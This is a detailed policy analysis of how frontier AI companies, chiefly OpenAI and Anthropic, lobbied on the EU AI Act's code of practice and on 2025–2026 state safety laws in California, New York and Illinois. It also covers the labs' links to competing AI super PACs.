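Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that works to expose corporate lobbying, argued in *Byte by byte* (2023) that technology companies had enjoyed disproportionate, often top-level access to officials that year. It also argued that the companies had largely prevented requirements for foundation models that the group considered much needed.

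### Who had access to the drafting of the code

Parliament and Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. It requires every provider of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers that come with the models' capabilities. The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the law.

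The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, who began drafting the code in September 2024. Around 1,000 people and organizations took part, but not on equal terms. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation of the process based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the experts invited model providers to dedicated workshops. The reported invitees included 15 American companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

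About 350 other organizations could attend only the working groups and crowded plenary sessions. Participants there could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on which ones the organizers should answer. Insiders said the organizers never circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, despite committing to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said the organizers told them at that point to expect only minor changes.

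The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the workshops with model developers as one of three channels for feedback, alongside a survey and the working groups. The dispute is over whether the workshops were unfair. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the workshops as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. It is also hard to write workable tests for frontier models without talking to the people who run such tests, but that would justify technical meetings with published minutes better than closed meetings without them.

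The complaints continued into the final weeks. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access.

Because the code was voluntary, these companies had leverage they would not have had over a statute. The Commission needed the largest developers to sign, because a code without them would have achieved little. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to concede just "enough to get them to sign". Their leverage was limited, though, because the Act's duties bind companies whether they sign or not.

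### How the duties changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory found the clearest match between lobbying and the code's text in the list of risks. The second draft required providers to look for and reduce systemic risks, such as nuclear threats and loss of human oversight, but made it largely optional to address "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments a paper asking the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list. The two papers used identical wording for this request, which suggests that the companies had coordinated or worked from a shared text.

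The third draft, published in March 2025, made that change. A provider now had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The draft also softened the copyright rules. For example, a duty to check whether outside datasets respected copyright became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Eight current and former members of the Parliament expressed "great concern" to the Commission about the treatment of risks. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that providers could refuse to tell the businesses using their models about any optional risk they had chosen not to examine.

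The drafters' stated reason for the change did not depend on lobbying. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* summarizes their argument that developers cannot know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications should be responsible for any that violate human rights. Technology companies had long made the same argument, and OpenAI's white paper used a version of it.

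The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Its 40 measures cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The drafters compromised on fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that the list of named systemic risks still omits these rights, but each developer must also use a broad set of factors to compile its own list of risks its model might create. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, said that members of the Parliament had won back important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that model providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

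A source at a nonprofit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Nuclear threats and loss of control, dangers of the kind the labs' own safety frameworks already dealt with, stayed on the mandatory list. Discrimination, which the frameworks mostly leave out, became optional. The code thus moved closer to what the labs had already promised, which fits both the extension and the capture accounts.

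The published evidence is uneven across companies. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it names OpenAI and Anthropic only as guests at the workshops, so its report doesn't establish what either asked for there. It also doesn't show whether any company's safety researchers agreed with the papers, which is evidence the override account depends on. As with the Act itself, the US government pressed in the same direction as the companies. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory the letter also called for a pause in applying the Act.

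### Who signed and why

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also objected that the code went further than the Act and would slow AI development in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

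xAI gave its reasons two weeks later. The company said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were an overreach (The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Because it signed one chapter, it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

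xAI's choice makes Meta's harder to explain. If Meta's quarrel was with copyright or paperwork, it could have signed the safety chapter alone. It may have feared that the chapter would weigh heavily on a company that releases open models, as it had argued about SB 1047, but the reasons that Kaplan gave were about the code in general. Meta therefore turned down even the part nearest to the safety promises it had made in 2023.

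The Decoder reported that OpenAI presented the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

These signatures are weak evidence that a lab wanted the duties. The Act was already law when the companies had to decide, and the Commission was offering signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offered other providers. A lab that disliked the code might still have signed it to reduce its legal costs. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is stronger evidence of what the company wanted, because that bill might have failed.

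### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

On July 3, 2025, a week before the final code appeared, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act. The request, reported in Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, included the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission declined. According to The Decoder, Mistral was among the companies that wanted the delay. The French lab, which had joined the Seoul commitments, still signed the code.

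In November the Commission partly changed course by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's laws on data and AI. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal on the AI rules on May 7, 2026, and critics described the deal as caving in to large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The amendments postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028.

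The delay applied only to the high-risk rules, which OpenAI tried in 2022 to keep from covering its models. The Commission began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, which apply to frontier labs directly, on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Labs still gain something from the delay, since customers who build hiring or education tools on their models have longer to comply.

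The Commission's proposal tightened supervision of the labs in one respect. It put the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, in direct charge of any AI system whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). ChatGPT would fit that description. A lab might welcome answering to one regulator instead of 27 national ones, or it might fear that the AI Office would be better informed than they are.

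*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers. It found that seven of eight major changes closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Much of the comparison concerns data, not safety. Trade associations wanted firmer legal grounds for training models on personal data without consent, and the Commission proposed to allow it. Google asked the German government for an exemption from requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The change on training data would help all frontier labs, but it does not affect their promises to test models for dangerous capabilities.

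Here too, a match between the proposal and the industry's request does not prove influence. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Commission's consultations on the Act had exposed bottlenecks and delays, and CMS, a law firm, defended the postponement by arguing that companies and authorities must be able to carry out the rules. The two campaign groups do have evidence of effort, as they put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. But the industry had also asked for relief from the duties on general-purpose models and did not get it.

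The Commission can now demand access to models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers took effect, OpenAI described how its safety work lined up with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same month, a group of researchers, nonprofits and members of the Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They warned that the most demanding duties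 still rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

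## State safety laws of 2025 and 2026 and OpenAI's reversal in Illinois

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the American state bills could still fail when the labs took positions on them. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for frontier developers. During that period, OpenAI first asked California to accept other commitments in place of state rules, then later supported the strictest of the three laws. Some of its employees had been pushing for this change, but OpenAI also faced several other pressures to make it.

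### SB 53 and the subpoenas

In SB 53 Scott Wiener asked for much less than he had in SB 1047. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All three states define that risk almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that evades control.

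Wiener's new bill omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its checks on computing customers and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Before the final vote, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, after that cut. By then, Anthropic had already committed in its RSP to most of what the bill required.

Chris Lehane's letter to Newsom the month before, which warned about startups leaving, also asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it would have had almost nothing new to do. California partly adopted this approach, since the state can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own.

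OpenAI welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company listed it among the state laws it "has supported". That describes OpenAI's position after the signing better than its lobbying before, because Lehane's earlier letter had not endorsed the bill.

The worst quarrel over SB 53 became public in October 2025, after the bill became law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that had campaigned for the bill, disclosed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. According to the column *The Fixer's Dilemma*, the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said OpenAI was using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to frighten critics, by implying that Musk secretly funded Encode.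 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that more groups had received subpoenas than people had first realized.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on X that subpoenas were a routine part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. That is a fair reason to ask Encode about money, but a poor one to ask for a lawyer's correspondence with legislators, which had no obvious bearing on whether Musk was paying him.

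Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the episode did not look good and that he might be putting his career at risk by commenting. Few people in his position at any lab have criticized their employer's conduct toward safety advocates so openly. But he was objecting to a legal tactic after the fight over the bill had ended, so his post does not show whether safety staff had input into Lehane's letter.

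### What New York gave up

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably tougher than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for third-party audits because of industry opposition.

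Governor Hochul then proposed to replace the whole act with SB 53's wording, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that December. The compromise she signed dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower provisions.

In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that the company had no official position on the act, but he complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Lehane made a similar argument in California two months later. The argument was no stronger coming from Anthropic, because the New York bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. OpenAI paid lobbyists in New York that year, but the payments do not show which side it took. Both companies supported the version Hochul signed but said they would still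 prefer a federal law.

Neither lab publicly backed New York's bill while it contained a ban on unsafe releases, although both had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. On this bill, Anthropic's policy position diverged from its safety commitments, as OpenAI's did. It is not clear from this sequence of events whether either lab asked Hochul for the cuts. Because Alex Bores had sponsored the act in the Assembly, a super PAC ran a multimillion-dollar campaign against him when he ran for Congress.

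### Preemption and reverse federalism

Federal preemption would make most of these state fights pointless, and the two labs approached it differently. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI suggested giving companies relief from the hundreds of AI bills then pending in the states in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

House Republicans soon put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times that June as far too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Anthropic says it would prefer a single national rule, but it disagreed with OpenAI about what the public should get in exchange for giving up state laws. Amodei wanted a binding duty, while OpenAI had offered voluntary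 cooperation.

Senator Ted Cruz kept pressing for preemption after the vote. That autumn, the policy writers Dean Ball, whom OpenAI has since hired, and Anton Leicht set off a debate over whether safety advocates should make a deal. President Trump's order against state AI laws that December relied on federal funding and enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. But an executive order cannot preempt state laws the way a statute can, and states kept legislating.

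By spring 2026 the industry's push for a friendly federal law was foundering, and Lehane was persuading Democratic states to pass laws that would advance his own plan for a national framework, according to Bordelon (2026) in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. This "reverse federalism," described earlier, gave OpenAI a reason to want state laws, provided that they matched.

### A shield against the largest disasters

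The first Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, did not match other states' laws. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed it on February 4, 2026. According to Transformer, he described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), a report on the April 9 hearing, uses the same words.

Cunningham's Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These are the deaths or serious injuries of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it. To be protected, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally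 or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model.

Ordinarily, people can sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness is much harder to prove, because it generally means that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Suppose a lab carelessly skips a test that any competent rival would have run, and its model then helps someone make a nerve agent. If the attack killed or seriously injured 40 people, their families could sue the lab for negligence, but if it harmed 400, the shield would block those suits. The bill would have protected labs from negligence claims over the disasters that safety frameworks exist to prevent, while leaving them exposed to claims over smaller ones.

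The safety duties were only conditions for getting the shield. A lab that published nothing would have gone without protection but broken no rule. The only violation the bill defined was making a false or misleading statement when certifying an agreement with a federal agency.

A developer that already had a comparable protocol could also qualify for the shield by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had proposed the same two alternatives to Newsom the previous August. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and had signed the EU code, so it could plausibly have obtained the shield without making any new commitments.

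Anthropic publicly opposed the bill within a week of the hearing. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). His objection was consistent with the company's letters on SB 1047, in which it had asked California to rely less on rules before a disaster and more on liability after it. SB 3444 would have provided neither, leaving only a lab's reputation to hold it to its promises.

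Legal scholars also criticized the approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that a company's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot companies to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. It would also have required them to report most serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Munis reported that the bill would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

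### From SB 3444 to SB 315

In the second week of May, Illinois Senate Democrats introduced eight AI bills after weeks of private talks that included both labs. The most important was SB 315. It began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, and the senators later replaced its entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

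The new text closely followed SB 53 and the RAISE Act and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, announced the company's support for the bill on May 13, and that a lobbyist for Anthropic told a Senate committee that Anthropic supported it too.

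In the same week, Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had represented OpenAI in Illinois, wrote in testimony obtained by Transformer, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards. She said the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and some people had mistaken this for endorsement.

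SB 315 dropped the child protection duties, and in that respect it was weaker than the bill Anthropic preferred. Moore reported that Anthropic supported a House bill that kept them. Edly-Allen said she had switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the negotiations, but she did not say whose they were.

Later amendments made the bill stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes them to the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. The amendments specified who may act as an auditor and added to what a framework must contain. They also moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert does not say who requested which change, so Anthropic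 may have asked for the delay, the stricter wording, or both.

The audit clause drew the most opposition. TechNet, to which OpenAI belongs, complained that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. NetChoice, another industry group, argued that no profession able to do such audits existed yet or could exist by 2028. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, said the cost would fall on startups, although the audit requirement has the same revenue threshold as SB 53.

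The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21. The House approved it unanimously six days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 3444 never came to a vote.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an auditor under SB 315 will check whether a lab complies with its own framework. A lab with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. The audit can narrow the gap between policy and practice, but an auditor can do little about the gap that Bromley and Powell thought more important, between a policy and its purpose. Still, the audit requirement is the first American legal duty that lets an outsider find out whether a lab did what it said.

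| Bill | Main content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance, then welcomed the law | Endorsed it before the final vote | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar, after Hochul's rewrite | Lobbied on it, then supported the final version | Had doubts about the first version, then supported the final one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
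| SB 3444, Illinois | Liability shield | Testified for it in April, disowned the shield in May | Opposed it | No vote |
| SB 3261, Illinois | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Backed SB 3444 instead | Supported it | Sponsor moved to SB 315 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Like SB 53, with yearly audits | Supported it from May | Supported it and asked for amendments | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

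### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI says its position barely changed because it had never supported the liability shield. Its April statement to Wired is compatible with that. A spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The spokesperson did not mention liability.

But a supporter of SB 3444 could not easily stay neutral on the liability shield, because the rest of the bill set the conditions for receiving it. The sponsor also credited OpenAI with initiating the bill, and a company that does so can usually get a clause it dislikes removed. OpenAI corrected the supposed misunderstanding only after more than a month of headlines such as *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

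Employee pressure is the explanation for the reversal that matters most for the override account. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff expressed disappointment over the Illinois bill, and that OpenAI dropped its support in the weeks that followed. The order of events fits this explanation, but the report gives little detail, and what it gives comes largely from one unnamed employee. Staff also confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May, but the reported subject was a super PAC, and the meeting may have taken place after the reversal. It is also unclear how many of the disappointed employees worked on safety.

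Bad press came earlier and was more visible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". On April 17, a week after the first stories, Munis found that OpenAI still supported the bill, and a company spokesperson highlighted its work on safety laws in California and New York. If coverage alone had been enough, OpenAI would probably have retreated sooner.

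Anthropic's opposition made the coverage worse for OpenAI, because reporters could describe a contest between two rivals, one of which wanted to be answerable for catastrophes. It also kept the industry from presenting a united front to senators. Under the competition account, OpenAI should move toward a close rival's position in those conditions, and it did, although nobody at the company has said that competition was the reason.

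The bill's poor prospects best explain the timing of OpenAI's reversal, since the clause it disowned had almost no chance of becoming law. Experts had told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate repeatedly pushed back the committee's deadline, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22. Capitol News Illinois reported that by mid-May even Cunningham was speaking for the package that contained SB 315.

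A reader of an Illinois political site suggested more cynically, in a comment under Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*, that the company had asked for the best case to leave itself room to negotiate. SB 315, which neither shields labs from liability nor creates new liability, would be a plausible outcome of such a negotiation.

None of this explains why OpenAI went on to support audits. It could have let SB 3444 die without commenting on its replacement. Transformer believes this was the first time the company had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. Reverse federalism partly explains the choice, since OpenAI wanted a third large state to follow California and New York. But the audits set Illinois apart from those states, and the American Innovators Network complained that they broke the agreed pattern.

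Lehane's worries about public opinion may explain more of the reversal. On May 12, a day before O'Leary's announcement, he said that AI companies could be crushed by bad politics if they did not share the wealth they created, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). Supporting a popular bill that was about to pass was an easy way to earn some goodwill, especially since the audits were more than a year and a half away. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* also observed that the endorsements suggest neither lab expected compliance to be burdensome.

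OpenAI most likely gave up the shield because it was failing and embarrassing, and backed SB 315 because that suited a strategy Lehane already had. Staff complaints pushed in the same direction and may have made the decision easier. Showing that they had more influence would require a case in which OpenAI gave up something it could still have won.

### After Illinois

Lehane soon added audits to his strategy. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which OpenAI published on July 15, he named three elements that every state law should share: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that extra provisions risked "policy creep" and argued that states should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Kwon had made much the same case against SB 1047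 two years earlier.

By September 9, Lehane had loosened those limits. He announced support for four California bills, including SB 813, which would have the state designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would regulate AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only Newsom. OpenAI's support for audits in a Massachusetts bill that legislators were still considering is better evidence of a lasting change, because it could burden the company.

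He also called for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had offered the White House voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws.

In May, Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency rules in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. By June he and Representative Lori Trahan had a joint bill, which Transformer covered in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would trade child safety and deepfake protections for some form of preemption, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. President Trump signed an order that June that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. Congress had still not enacted a national standard in September, when Lehane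 urged it to act before it adjourned.

By supporting SB 315, OpenAI helped make a preemption deal like the one it proposed in March 2025 harder to get. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, said safety advocates would not accept a weak preemption deal now that states had stronger laws. In September Lehane wrote that Congress could eventually codify what the states had built, but he did not say whether a state could then keep a stricter law.

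## Super PACs and the OpenAI employees who objected

OpenAI supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that spent more than $8 million trying to keep the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. OpenAI says Brockman was acting for himself. If so, outsiders can learn little about the company's position from the super PAC's campaigns. Many people in Washington did not believe OpenAI's explanation, and several OpenAI researchers gave their own money to the other side.

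### Who set up Leading the Future

The super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing. Its announced supporters included Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and to back friendly candidates from both parties. It planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three are the states that later enacted frontier safety laws.

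Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation. It wants a single national framework in place of state laws. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025.

Most of the money came from two sources. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, which was half of the $50 million they had committed together, according to federal filings described in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, an OpenAI investor, gave another $50 million (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). The main super PAC had received $75.8 million by June 30, 2026, about a third of it from the Brockmans.

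No one has reported a donation from Chris Lehane to Leading the Future, but he helped create it. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs had early conversations about industry-friendly policy. Lehane told Wired that he was no longer involved and wanted the group to be independent. Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had set up. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was Fairshake's spokesman.

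### The campaign against Alex Bores

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, was an obvious first target for an AI version of this method.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge analyzed federal records and found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending. Fearn, who included smaller groups, counted roughly $27 million in outside spending, more than $19 million of it for Bores.

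Bores lost narrowly, although his side had outspent the other by more than two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, the law that had made Bores a target. The endorsement makes more sense if the campaign was meant to warn other legislators who might sponsor such bills than if it was meant to change New York's rules.

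### Anthropic's $40 million

Public First began months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works alongside three super PACs, one of which supports Republican candidates. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

The $40 million total comes from Anthropic's own announcements. Federal election filings cannot confirm it because the money went to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Public First Action may spend both gifts on public education and policy, but not to influence any candidate's election.

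The February announcement was much vaguer, and many news organizations reported that the money would pay for election campaigns. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The mistake probably helped Public First, since candidates thought a very rich company was backing it. Anthropic also benefited from the apparent connection to a super PAC, although its own conditions ruled one out. OpenAI spent much of 2026 denying that it had such a connection.

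A restricted gift can still raise the limit on a nonprofit's election spending. The Internal Revenue Service allows this kind of nonprofit to do some campaign work if that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. For example, if other donors give it $60 million, it can spend just under $30 million on elections. If a company then adds $40 million for education alone, the budget rises to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million. Nobody has shown that Public First Action used Anthropic's money this way.

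Dario Amodei's personal gift had no such restriction. He gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. He and five other Anthropic employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). If Brockman's gift is evidence of what OpenAI wants, then Amodei's is evidence of what Anthropic wants, and the inference is easier in Amodei's case because Anthropic openly funds the same network.

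The Campaign Legal Center criticizes both sides, arguing that a few companies and investors with a financial stake in AI rules are using their money to drown out everyone else. This objection applies whether or not Anthropic's proposals are good. A more specific charge is that the proposals benefit Anthropic. Public First Action supports export controls on chips, which burden Chinese competitors. In July Anthropic also called for action against distillation, and such action would make its models harder to copy.

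Anthropic (2026) had answered the general charge when it made the first gift, writing that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. As with SB 53, exempting small companies does not help Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic's July proposals are a better answer, as they would let governments check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. A lab seeking only an advantage would probably not ask for a power that officials could use against its own next model. The distillation proposal is different because Anthropic would benefit from it and bear almost none of the burden.

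Rivalry also played a part in Anthropic's decision. In February the company complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, as one would expect from the competition account. By July it was giving another reason, the growing power of models such as its own Claude Mythos Preview.

### What the money won in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Campaign Legal Center reports a larger total, more than $180 million, because it counts donations, including those to nonprofits, rather than super PAC spending on races. The Center also names OpenAI as a donor, though OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC.

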